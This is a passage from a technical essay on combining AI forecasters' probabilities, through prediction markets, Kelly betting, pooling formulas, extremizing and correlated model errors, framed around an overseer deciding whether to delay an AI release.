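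The mean belief of 4.8% is not necessarily the right probability for the release. If the ten have read a test report that the ninety missed, the best estimate may be close to 30%, and Manski's price of 10 cents would be closer to it than the mean belief is. But that would be luck, because the price would still be 10 cents if the ten believed 11% or 99%.

### Why prices move too little on news

An overseer may watch how a price changes when a new safety test comes out. Ottaviani and Sørensen studied how prices change when traders start with different opinions but all see the same news and agree on what it implies.

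Suppose the release candidate fails a test that dangerous systems fail five times as often as safe ones. By Bayes' rule, each forecaster multiplies its odds by five. The ninety go from 2% to 9.3% and the ten go from 30% to 68%, so the mean belief rises from 4.8% to 15.2%. On Manski's assumptions, the price stays at 10 cents because ten forecasters still have beliefs above 10% and ninety still have beliefs below it.

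That case is extreme because it has only two clusters. With a smooth spread of beliefs, the price rises, but by less than it should. As Yes contracts get more expensive, the optimists can afford fewer of them, while No contracts get cheaper and the pessimists can afford more. Some former pessimists have to switch to buying Yes to restore the balance. The marginal trader, whose belief equals the price, is then someone who started out more sceptical than the previous marginal trader.

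The price can still underreact when budgets have no cap. With logarithmic utility, the price in the example rises from 4.8 to 15.2 cents, while a single forecaster that started at 4.8% and saw the same test would go to 20.1%. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the price underreacts whenever traders disagree and take more risk as they get richer. With constant absolute risk aversion, the price rises from 2.7 to 12.2 cents, exactly as a single forecaster's probability would.

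Prices underreact more when traders disagree more, which could explain the favourite–longshot bias, a common pattern in betting markets in which unlikely outcomes happen less often than their prices imply. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's illustration, risk-neutral traders have initial opinions spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The log-odds of the price then move only half as far as they should, and a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of about 1.2% for an observer who started at 50%. Real markets seem to be far more accurate than this, since Dickerson and colleagues found good overall calibration in their million forecasts. But initial opinions could easily be very far apart when the forecast is about a new kind of AI system.

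### How money moves to accurate traders

In 1956 J. L. Kelly showed that maximizing expected log wealth gives a gambler's money the highest long-run growth rate. A Kelly bettor with belief q puts a fraction (q − π)/(1 − π) of its wealth on Yes if q is above the price π, and (π − q)/π on No if q is below it. At 4.8 cents, each of the ten bets 26% of its wealth on Yes. Each of the ninety bets 58% on No, because it is almost sure of a small gain.

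In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) analyzed how Kelly bettors' wealth changes over a series of questions. If a trader gives an event probability q and the market price is π, the trader's wealth is multiplied by q/π if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − π) if it doesn't. This is Bayes' rule, with each trader's share of the money used as the probability that this trader is the right one to follow.

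Suppose everyone repeats their forecast for each new release. If the first release goes ahead and causes a serious incident, the ten's share of the money rises from 10% to 62.5%, and the price for the next release starts at 19.5 cents. If the first release causes no incident, the ten's share falls to 7.4% and the next price starts at 4.1 cents. After five releases without an incident, the price is 2.6 cents.

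Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved a bound on the market's log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. For any sequence of outcomes, the market's total log loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the money. If a hundred traders start with equal wealth, the excess is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, which is the loss from giving a 1% probability, once, to an event that happens.

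But the comparison is with the best trader, who may not be very accurate. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Kets, Pennock and colleagues, studies traders who never change their beliefs and bet repeatedly on an event with a fixed probability. If all of them follow the Kelly rule, the most accurate trader ends up with all the money and the price converges to that trader's belief.

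Suppose 8% of releases lead to serious incidents. A forecast of 2% then scores better on log loss than a forecast of 30%, as it would for any true rate up to about 11%. The ninety forecasting 2% therefore gradually take all the money, and the price converges to 2 cents. The overseer would then approve every release, although the true rate is above the threshold. The plain average, 4.8%, would also be too low, but closer to the true rate.

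Smaller bets make the price move less after each outcome. A fractional Kelly bettor stakes a fixed part of the Kelly amount, such as a quarter. If every trader uses the same fraction, the price is still the wealth-weighted mean belief, but money changes hands more slowly. With quarter-Kelly bets, an incident on the first release would raise the next price to 8.5 cents instead of 19.5. Kets and colleagues simulated two traders, with beliefs of 30% and 80%, betting on an event with a true probability of 60%. Under full Kelly betting, the price went to 80 cents. When the traders staked 1% of the Kelly amount, both survived and the price averaged about 60 cents. Kets and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that this holds generally as bets get very small.

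The drawback is a noisier price. In a simulation with one-fifth Kelly bets, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the price behaved like a frequency in which each outcome counted 4% less than the one after it, which is roughly equivalent to averaging the last 25 outcomes. At an incident rate of 8%, 25 releases include only two incidents on average, so one more or one fewer would change the price substantially.

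If traders keep their winnings across subjects, an agent that got rich on football matches would have a large influence on the price of a contract about an AI release, however well or badly it forecasts AI questions. Separate budgets for each subject would avoid this, but few questions about serious AI incidents have settled, so traders' budgets for that subject would stay nearly equal for years.

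### Which assumptions fit AI traders

Economists have to estimate the budgets and risk attitudes of human traders, but the operator of a market of AI traders can mostly set them. The operator can give every agent the same budget, decide whether winnings carry over, and tell the agents to maximize either expected profit or long-run growth. An agent that had a fixed budget for each question and perfectly followed an instruction to maximize expected profit would behave like the trader in Manski's model.

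An AI agent with play money also usually has nothing at stake outside the market, while a human trader may. Traders who would lose money if the event happened might buy Yes contracts as insurance, a case that He and Treich consider. If every trader in the overseer's pool stood to lose half its wealth in an incident, the log-utility price would be 9.2 cents instead of 4.8. Employees of the company releasing the system might be in that position.

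The assumption that traders take the price as given is reasonable for a hundred agents with small budgets, but less reasonable for ten agents that trade in turn against an automated market maker, because each trade moves the price.

All of these market models also assume that an agent bets according to what it believes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single number from a language model's answers, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and tested whether it could predict the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, the predictions were accurate enough to be useful. The evidence on betting is more mixed.

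Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models bet play money, at even odds, on whether other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. The models bet more when they were more likely to be right. The smallest bets, of up to 1,000 coins, won 74% of the time, and bets of at least 40,000 coins won 99% of the time. One model, Qwen 3 Max, bet roughly in the style of the Kelly criterion. The results don't show that the models bet the right amount, and Todasco didn't collect stated probabilities to compare with the stakes. Even odds also made the task easier than trading, since a trader has to compare its belief with a changing price.

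A test with real prices gave less consistent results. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, gave four models up to $100 of virtual money to bet on each of the tournament's 104 matches. The models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of the matches, but they bet very differently:

| Model | Total staked | Correlation of stake with confidence | Return |
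|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1,519 | −0.20 | −18% |
| GPT-5.5 | $1,471 | 0.53 | +8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $8,660 | 0.54 | +4% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | $6,305 | 0.85 | +10% |

Gemini bet on all but one of the matches and staked $84 on average, which is close to what Manski's trader would do. Ding and colleagues describe Grok's betting as "Kelly-like". That seems generous, because a Kelly bettor stakes nothing when the price matches its belief, however confident it is, and Grok's stakes were only weakly correlated (0.13) with the advantage it claimed over the market price. Claude's negative correlation came from betting more on unlikely results that it considered underpriced. A Kelly bettor might do that too, although Claude lost money on those bets.

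If these four models traded with one another, the price wouldn't match any single row of the earlier table. Gemini staked almost six times as much as GPT-5.5, so its opinions would influence the price much more, for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The returns are also weak evidence of skill, because favourites won more often than their odds implied. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any of the models made.

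Models that know the Kelly rule don't reliably follow it. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave five models a full season of English football to bet on and told them to maximize the long-term growth of their money. Nearly all of them discussed Kelly betting in their reasoning. But in 9 of the 25 runs, the model used neither the Kelly rule nor any other principled way to size its bets, and in 7 it wrote code for the rule and never used it. In one of these, Kimi K2.5 accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. All five models lost money on average, and the best lost 8%. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

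A model's bets can also contradict its stated beliefs. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) cites research that found such contradictions to be frequent in several settings, including prediction-market betting. If such models traded in a market, the price would depend on their betting habits as well as their beliefs, so an operator couldn't work out the price from the probabilities they gave when asked.

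Operators can avoid most of this by having code, rather than the model, set the size of each bet. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in which a language model supplies the probability and ordinary code calculates a quarter-Kelly bet and enforces limits on losses. It cites *Prediction Arena* (2026), in which six models traded on Kalshi with $10,000 each and all lost money. Those models often ignored advice about risk in their prompts, but the limits written into the software held, such as a cap of 15% of the money on any one market.

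Code can guarantee that bets follow from the stated probabilities, but not that those probabilities are accurate. Wang and colleagues replayed 58 past trades and lost 55.5% with stakes proportional to the model's estimated advantage over the price, compared with 10.7% with equal stakes. The model was apparently most wrong where it disagreed most with the market. Quarter-Kelly bets combined with filters that rejected some trades made 15.9%, though on only 42 trades. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) reports that full Kelly betting wiped out many models' simulated bankrolls, because the rule treats every disagreement with the market as a real advantage. An agent that forecasts 100% would bet everything it has, so an operator who imposes the Kelly rule should also limit how extreme the forecasts can be.

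With the Kelly rule, equal budgets and small enough trades, the operator would know that the price is the mean belief on the first question (4.8% in the overseer's case) and a mean weighted by past success on later ones. But the operator could calculate the same number without a market, from the stated probabilities and the record of earlier questions. Manski recommended asking informed people for their probabilities directly, which is easy to do with AI forecasters. A market gives the overseer more information only if the agents learn from one another's trades and change their beliefs as the price moves.

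## What averaging does to a set of probabilities

An overseer who follows Manski's advice and asks the hundred forecasters for their probabilities still has to choose a formula for combining them. The three most common formulas give 2%, 2.7% and 4.8%, all below the 6% threshold. But if the forecasters have different evidence, the best estimate can lie outside the range of these three results, and even outside the range of the individual forecasts.

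### Median, linear pool and log-odds pool

The median is the middle forecast once all of them are in order, or the average of the middle two if their number is even. For n forecasts p_1 to p_n, the equal-weight linear pool is

p = (1/n) Σ p_i,

and the equal-weight log-odds pool is the p that satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (1/n) Σ ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)).

The overseer's pool has ninety forecasts of 2% and ten of 30%. The median is 2%, and the linear pool, which is the mean belief, is 4.8%. In log-odds, 2% is −3.89 and 30% is −0.85, so the average of the hundred forecasts is −3.59, which converts back to 2.7%.

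| Formula | Result | Result if the ten said 99% | Forecasts of 30% needed for a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.0% | 2.0% | 50 |
| Log-odds pool | 2.7% | 4.6% | 38 |
| Linear pool | 4.8% | 11.7% | 15 |

Each formula makes a different assumption about the ten dissenters. The linear pool is correct if exactly one of the hundred forecasts is right and all are equally likely to be that one, so the chance that the ten are right is 10%. An overseer who has read the ten forecasters' reasoning may have a better estimate of that chance. If it is x, and the ninety are right otherwise, the probability of an incident is 2% plus x times 28 percentage points, which exceeds 6% when x is above one in seven.

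The log-odds pool suits forecasters that have read the same evidence and misjudge its strength by random amounts, because such errors tend to cancel on the log-odds scale. The two tight clusters here don't look much like random error, though. The median doesn't depend on how far the ten dissenters are from the rest, which is useful if they share a faulty scaffold and harmful if they have found a real test report. *Forecast combinations* also describes trimmed pools, which drop some forecasts before averaging. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth here would remove all ten dissenters and give a pooled forecast of 2%.

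The log-odds pool is also very sensitive to forecasts near zero. Suppose the ninety forecast 2% only because their scaffold has a floor, and would otherwise forecast 0.01%. Without the floor, the linear pool would fall from 4.8% to 3.0%, but the log-odds pool would fall from 2.7% to 0.02%. A single forecast of exactly zero takes the log-odds pool to zero regardless of the other ninety-nine. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also sets the pool to zero in this case, unless another forecaster gives 100%, in which case it sets the pool to 50%.

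### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too timid

In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated unless the forecasts are always identical. The average also lacks sharpness because it stays too close to the base rate.

In the basket of coins, the average was too low when two forecasters each saw heads on separate flips (67% instead of 80%). It is too high when one sees heads and the other sees tails. The forecaster who sees heads still says 67%, but the one who sees tails says 0%, because a two-headed coin can't land tails. Their average is 33%, when the correct probability is 0%.

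The general proof for two forecasters uses simple algebra. Let p_1 and p_2 be their forecasts, and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster is calibrated, Y averages 0.3 on the questions where it forecasts 30%, so the product of forecast and outcome averages 0.3 × 0.3. The same holds at every other forecast value, so over all questions p_1Y has the same average as p_1², and p_2Y has the same average as p_2².

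Now let m be the average of the two forecasts, (p_1 + p_2)/2. Over all questions, mY averages the same as (p_1² + p_2²)/2. If m were calibrated, mY would also average the same as m². But

m² = (p_1² + p_2²)/2 − (p_1 − p_2)²/4,

so m² is smaller on average, by a quarter of the mean squared disagreement. The two can be equal only if the forecasters never disagree.

The pool has no overall bias, since each forecaster's average forecast equals the base rate. So if mY is larger on average than m², events must tend to happen more often than the pool forecasts when its forecast is high, and less often when it is low. Greater disagreement among the forecasters makes the pool more underconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the result to forecasts of quantities such as temperature, using the fact that an average of imperfectly correlated variables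 varies less than the most variable of them.

The theorem assumes calibrated forecasters, but averaging can improve calibration when forecasters are overconfident. Suppose 10% of the events in some class happen, and every forecaster says either 0% or 20%, at random. Each forecaster is miscalibrated, but the average of many of them is close to 10%. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pools do well in practice. Averaging probably helps in the same way when AI forecasters' answers change from run to run. So an overseer would need to know how much of the disagreement is noise, which averaging removes, and how much comes from different evidence, which averaging partly wastes.

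### Two forecasts of 30%

Suppose 10% of comparable releases lead to a serious incident. Two calibrated forecasters start from that base rate, study a new release, and both estimate a 30% chance of a serious incident. Every formula for averaging their forecasts also gives 30%.

If they found separate evidence, that answer is much too low. The base rate corresponds to odds of 1/9 and a forecast of 30% to odds of 3/7, so each forecaster's evidence multiplied the odds by 27/7, or about 3.9. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, given whether or not an incident will happen, Bayes' rule applies both factors:

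1/9 × 27/7 × 27/7 = 81/49,

which is a probability of 62%. If both forecasters read the same test report, the factor applies only once and the answer is 30%. If they share half of their evidence, measured in log-odds, the answer is 46%.

As with the coins, the reports alone don't show which case applies, but the forecasters' past record may help. Calibrated forecasters that always have the same evidence will agree on every question, while those with separate evidence will often disagree. This clue is weaker with AI forecasters, because two runs with the same evidence can disagree by chance.

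The combined probability also depends on the base rate. If 30% of comparable releases led to incidents, two forecasts of 30% would mean that neither forecaster had learned anything, and the combined probability would be 30% even if they had separate evidence. If the base rate were 50%, both would have found reassuring evidence, and the combined probability would be 16% if that evidence were independent. Peng and colleagues tested a rule that uses the average of the two forecasts in place of the base rate, so it returns 30% for two forecasts of 30%, whatever the base rate is.

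### Extremizing

Extremizing is a correction for this timidity. The usual version multiplies the log-odds pool by a number d:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (d/n) Σ ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)).

With d equal to 1, this is the ordinary log-odds pool. A larger d pushes the result away from 50%. Peng and colleagues credit Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) with two reasons for doing this. First, probabilities are bounded, so a forecast that should be 1% can be at most one point too low but many points too high, and noise pulls the average towards 50%. Second, forecasters hold partly independent information, as in the 62% case.

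To fit d, an analyst tries different values on settled questions and keeps the one with the best score. Satopää and colleagues showed that the best amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. In the example of the two forecasters, measured from the base rate of 10%, the right d is 2 for separate evidence, 1.5 for half-shared evidence and 1 for identical evidence. An overseer who used 2 when both had read the same report would count that report twice and announce 62% instead of 30%. With a hundred forecasters, an overseer who started from a base rate of 5% and wrongly treated all the forecasts as independent evidence would put the probability of an incident below one in a billion billion.

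Extremizing from 50% can even go in the wrong direction when the event is rare. A d of √3, or about 1.73, which Alur and colleagues took from earlier work by Neyman and Roughgarden, turns the two forecasts of 30% into 19%. But both forecasters found evidence that raised the probability from 10%, so the correction should move the pool up if it moves it at all. Replacing each log-odds value with its distance from the log-odds of the base rate solves this, but someone then has to supply the base rate. For the overseer's hundred forecasters, with d at √3, the results are:

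| Base rate used | Log-odds pool of 2.7% becomes | Linear pool of 4.8% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the usual formula) | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 14.1% |

Only the last figure in the last row would lead to a delay. If incidents are very rare, a pooled forecast of 4.8% means the forecasters have found something worrying, and extremizing strengthens the warning. The usual formula instead makes the release look about eight times safer than it did under the linear pool.

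A d that works for one set of forecasters may not suit another. Alur and colleagues found that their AI system's forecasts were too close to 50%, and that the best d for it, chosen in hindsight, was 2.27. In a 2025 test, Nel found that leading models were overconfident on Kalshi questions, which calls for a d below 1. The best d for the human superforecasters on ForecastBench was 1.72, but Satopää and colleagues report that a superforecaster team's average forecast often needs little or no extremizing. This is probably because the ForecastBench superforecasters worked largely alone, while members of a team share what they find. If AI forecasters get better at search and all find the same documents, a d fitted to last year's forecasts will be too large.

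A correction also helps less when it is fitted on different questions from the ones it is applied to. Alur and colleagues fitted several corrections twice, once on the test questions (leaving out the one being corrected) and once on an older set. The uncorrected Brier score was 0.1140. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.1071 when fitted on the test questions but only to 0.1104 when fitted on the older set, losing about half the gain. Isotonic regression lost most of its gain, scoring 0.1097 when fitted on the test questions and 0.1134 when fitted on the older set. It can fit any rising curve, and more flexible corrections have more room to fit the peculiarities of the old questions.

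Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%, so the test is weak evidence about a release forecast near 6%. With d at √3, the usual formula turns 8% into 1.4%. If 8% was right, the change adds only 0.004 to the expected Brier score. The error would barely affect a fit to past scores, but it would still change the overseer's decision from delay to release.

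### Tests on pools of AI forecasters

For their AIA Forecaster, Alur and colleagues measured the effects of averaging, supervision and recalibration separately. These are the Brier scores on one round of ForecastBench questions, with ten runs per question:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run, chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| A language model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
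| A language model reads the ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| A supervisor agent searches for facts to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten runs, then Platt scaling with a coefficient of √3 | 0.1076 |

The mean and median score almost the same here, which is less surprising for ten runs of one system than for a pool with two distant clusters. On a separate set of market questions, most of the gain came from the first five runs, and the next ten added little.

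The supervisor's forecast replaced the mean only when it had high confidence in the change. These replacements improved the score by 0.0015, compared with 0.0064 from recalibration. But unlike a formula, the supervisor reads each agent's reasoning, so it could notice that two forecasts of 30% rest on the same article. Gneiting and Ranjan say the theoretically optimal strategy is to combine the information itself. They quote Dawid and colleagues, who explain that this is almost always impossible with human experts because they may have too much data to share, be bound by company confidentiality, or not know exactly what their opinions are based on. AI forecasters can at least share their search results, although a list of sources doesn't show which ones changed the forecast.

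A less accurate forecaster can still improve a pool. On 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. A linear pool of the two, with a third of the weight on the AI system, scored 0.106, better than either.

Peng and colleagues tested whether two weaker models could match a stronger one without using its forecasts. They sorted 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that every member had answered. In each group they set aside the best-scoring forecaster and formed pairs from the others, 1,121 pairs in all. They fitted the weights for combining each pair's forecasts on half of the questions and scored the pairs on the other half. The weights didn't have to add up to one, so the formula could also raise or lower all of a pair's forecasts.

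In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest forecaster, and in all 16 at least one pair came within 5% of the strongest forecaster's Brier score. With a plain average or fitted log-odds weights, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest forecaster in 8 groups. A pair could do this even when neither member was nearly as good as the strongest forecaster. Of the pairs with fitted linear weights, 69% had an expected calibration error no higher than the strongest forecaster's.

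The figure of 11 out of 16 overstates how well the method works, because a group counts as a success if any of its pairs wins, and the average group has 70 pairs. For someone who had to choose a pair in advance, a more useful figure is the share of all pairs that succeeded, which was 28% with fitted linear weights and 6% with a plain average. Peng and colleagues also used the test scores to decide which forecaster was strongest, and they describe the comparison as retrospective. Some ForecastBench questions have several related parts, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or only in one. The main experiment divided these parts between the two halves at random, which may have made the fitted weights look better than they would on new questions. A more secure finding is that the pair beat both of its members 96% of the time with fitted linear weights and 66% with a plain average.

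Pools of more than two brought little further gain. With fitted linear weights, the number of groups with a winning pool was 11 for pairs, 12 for sets of three, and 11 for both sets of four and sets of five.

Wilson reports that in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professional forecasters, while a team of the top ten scored −0.26. The full team typically gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did. Every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the top ten. Averaging reduces random errors, but it can't remove a mistake that most of the bots share, and weak bots can easily outnumber good ones.

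Metaculus also chose the top ten with hindsight, at least in the spring contest, where it took them from the final leaderboard. Some of those bots will have been lucky on that season's questions. An overseer has to choose ten bots before the outcomes are known, using their records on earlier questions, and should expect a result somewhat worse than −0.26.

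## When AI forecasters make the same mistakes

Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that forecasters share, so a pool of a hundred may be only as accurate as a few independent forecasters. A simple formula estimates how many independent forecasters the pool is equivalent to, but researchers often apply it to errors that are partly due to luck, which makes the result easy to misread.

### How many forecasters a pool is worth

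Suppose each of k forecasters makes errors with variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

[ks² + k(k − 1)rs²]/k² = s²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

For n forecasters with independent errors, it would be s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters,

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

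As k grows, n approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Correlation of errors | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The row for 0.77 matches the average correlation that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found between the errors of three language models from different companies. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without search, for probabilities on 568 settled Metaculus questions. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast of 30% had an error of 0.3 if the event didn't happen and −0.7 if it did. The correlations for the three pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. Spiro puts the effective number of models at about 1.3, but the formula gives 1.18 for three models, and 1.3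 is the ceiling for any number of models with this correlation.

### Luck looks like a shared mistake

Spiro measured errors against actual outcomes, which depend partly on chance. Suppose two forecasters both give a 10% probability to events that have a 10% chance of happening. Both have an error of 0.1 when the event doesn't happen and −0.9 when it does. Their errors are perfectly correlated, so they count as one forecaster, although neither has made a mistake.

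Let q be the best probability anyone could have given at the time. For a forecast p and an outcome y, the error is

p − y = (p − q) + (q − y).

The first part is the forecaster's own mistake. The second is chance, and it is the same for everyone. If the mistakes have variance m and correlation c, and chance has variance v, the measured correlation is

r = (cm + v)/(m + v).

Suppose q is 10% for every event, and each forecaster is typically 5 points off, independently of the others. Then v is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, m is 0.0025 and c is zero, so r is 0.97. A hundred such forecasters have an effective number of 1.03, yet their average would typically be only half a point from the right probability. The formula correctly describes the Brier score, which pooling barely improves because most of the score comes from chance. But an overseer with a threshold of 6% needs a forecast close to the right probability,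 and pooling helps a great deal with that.

Spiro's figures allow a rough separation of chance from shared mistakes. The models' Brier scores and average errors imply that the variance of their errors was about 0.163, of which 0.125 was common to a typical pair. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions. Chance can account for at most 0.084 of the common part, because even a perfect forecaster with the crowd's information would have had a Brier score equal to the variance due to chance. So at least 0.041 of the common part came from mistakes, and the correlation between the models' mistakes was between 0.52 and 0.77. At a correlation of 0.52, three models are equivalent to about 1.5 models with independent mistakes, and any number of them to at most 1.9.

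The estimate is crude. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as ones whose answers the models had probably memorised, and the calculation doesn't account for this. The crowd also had access to news that models without search lacked, so some of the models' shared error came from missing news rather than bad judgment, and search might reduce it.

The correlation of 0.77 also doesn't reflect any average error the forecasters share, because it is calculated after subtracting each forecaster's average error. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7, 12 and 14 points on average, so averaging their forecasts leaves an overestimate of 11 points. On technology questions, the overestimate was 25 points, although Spiro had only 24 of those questions.

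### Questions with fixed answers

Using questions that already have a right answer removes chance, so every error is a mistake. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* used such questions in a simulated market. The errors of agents running the same model had a correlation of 0.70, which made ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 40 left both this effective number and the market's accuracy roughly unchanged. For agents running different models, the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to 2.2 independent agents.

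The same experiments suggest that one cause of shared errors is preference optimization, which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer when they compare two. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the large one. But the test questions were about popular misconceptions, so they probably produced more shared errors than ordinary questions would.

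Larger panels of different models show a similar pattern. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong together on about 5% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. On forecasting questions, chance alone would produce that pattern, because better forecasters make smaller individual mistakes but face the same unpredictable outcomes. But these comparisons included multiple-choice questions with fixed answers, so chance isn't the whole explanation.

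Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separated the mistake that a model repeats on a question from the scatter between its runs. They asked 15 open-weight models to estimate 529 quantities and collected about 350 answers from each model to each question. In a typical model, the repeated mistake made up 91% of the variance and the scatter 9%. Pooling thirty runs reduced the error by 1.7% compared with a single run. If the errors on each question had been random around the right answer, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

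Different models did somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.59 between their single answers, but thirty of them would still count as only 1.65 independent models. Most of these models were small, and they were guessing quantities that ranged across many orders of magnitude, so the percentages may not carry over to strong models that forecast events. We also can't tell from the study whether the shared errors came from similar training texts or from something in the questions.

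In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of one language model with different proper scoring rules and tested them on 965 questions about news events. They used a statistical model to divide differences in Brier scores into bias, information and noise. Versions with similar scores had different mixtures of the three. The method could help an overseer find out whether a forecaster lacks evidence or leans in one direction. But the study compared versions of only one language model, so it doesn't show how much of the bias models from different developers share.

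### Choosing forecasters that differ

Comparing forecasts with one another instead of with outcomes removes the effect of chance. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) does this with an identity from earlier work on neural networks. For any question, the squared error of the average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. In the overseer's pool, that variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.28², or 0.007. The Brier score of the 4.8% average will therefore be 0.007 better than the members' average score, whether or not the release causes an incident.

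Averaging can't help much when forecasters barely disagree. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) collected forecasts for 104 football matches from seven models. The forecasts had an average correlation of 0.943, and pooling them improved on the average model's score by only 0.0047. The best model scored 0.497, about the same as the bookmakers' closing odds at 0.498. The models therefore probably agreed because they had drawn similar, sensible conclusions from the same information, rather than because they shared a mistake.

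Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best combination of five forecasts from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller model that they had trained for forecasting. All the models used the same scaffold. The researchers used 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus contest to score all 101 combinations with at most three forecasts from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

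Grok ranked third on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. Without it, the best available team scored 1.7 points lower on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other.

The general finding is plausible, but the choice of team may not be reliable, because Aitchison and colleagues selected and scored the team on the same 113 questions and gave no confidence intervals. They also raised any pooled forecast below 5% to 5%, so the results provide very little evidence about forecasts below the overseer's threshold.

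Choosing models for a pool only because they differ isn't a good approach, since a model can be unusual because it is worse than the others. Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse by Reasoning*, sorted 25 models into three groups by how similarly they reasoned on unrelated tasks. A team with the most typical model from each group got 81 of 100 yes-or-no forecasts right, against 80 for a vote of all 25. It was also slightly ahead on a second set of 100 questions. On that second set, more than 90% of random teams of the same size beat teams made of the most dissimilar models in each group.

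With enough settled questions, an analyst can use the results to estimate how much weight to give each model. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) asked 15 models, without search, about 94 Manifold questions that settled after all of the models' training data ended. The plain average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A logistic regression that learned a weight for each model from 160 earlier questions scored 0.241.

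The size of a model's weight correlated more with how different its errors were from the other models' errors (0.48) than with its accuracy ranking (−0.08). With only 15 models, the 0.48 correlation could be due to chance (the p-value is about 0.07). Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the pooled forecast.

Ignoring the models and forecasting 50% every time would have achieved most of the regression's improvement over the plain average (0.063 of 0.072). Douven also tested a formula that uses only the difference between two models' forecasts, and it scored 0.243. That formula can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, which protects it from the confident mistakes that hurt the average. Still, the regression did find some information. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, it gave the first a higher probability 63%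 of the time, while the plain average did so about half the time.

The regression beat the average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large gains on a few. Some models may have memorised the answers to the questions Douven used to fit the weights, which could have made the weights worse. The weights might also change a good deal with another set of questions, and an overseer would have no comparable set of settled questions about AI incidents to fit them on.

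### Copying the market price

AI forecasters may also agree because they were all given the same number. ForecastBench's prompts, for example, include a market price that is ten days old when the forecast is due. In August 2026, *The copier line*, a pseudonymous forum analysis, compared 527 entries with the market and found that 442 scored significantly worse than the price. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of 527 entries would look better by luck.

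Cassi AI's system and the superforecaster median came close, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Others had singled out both before the analysis, so there is a fair case for testing them without the correction.

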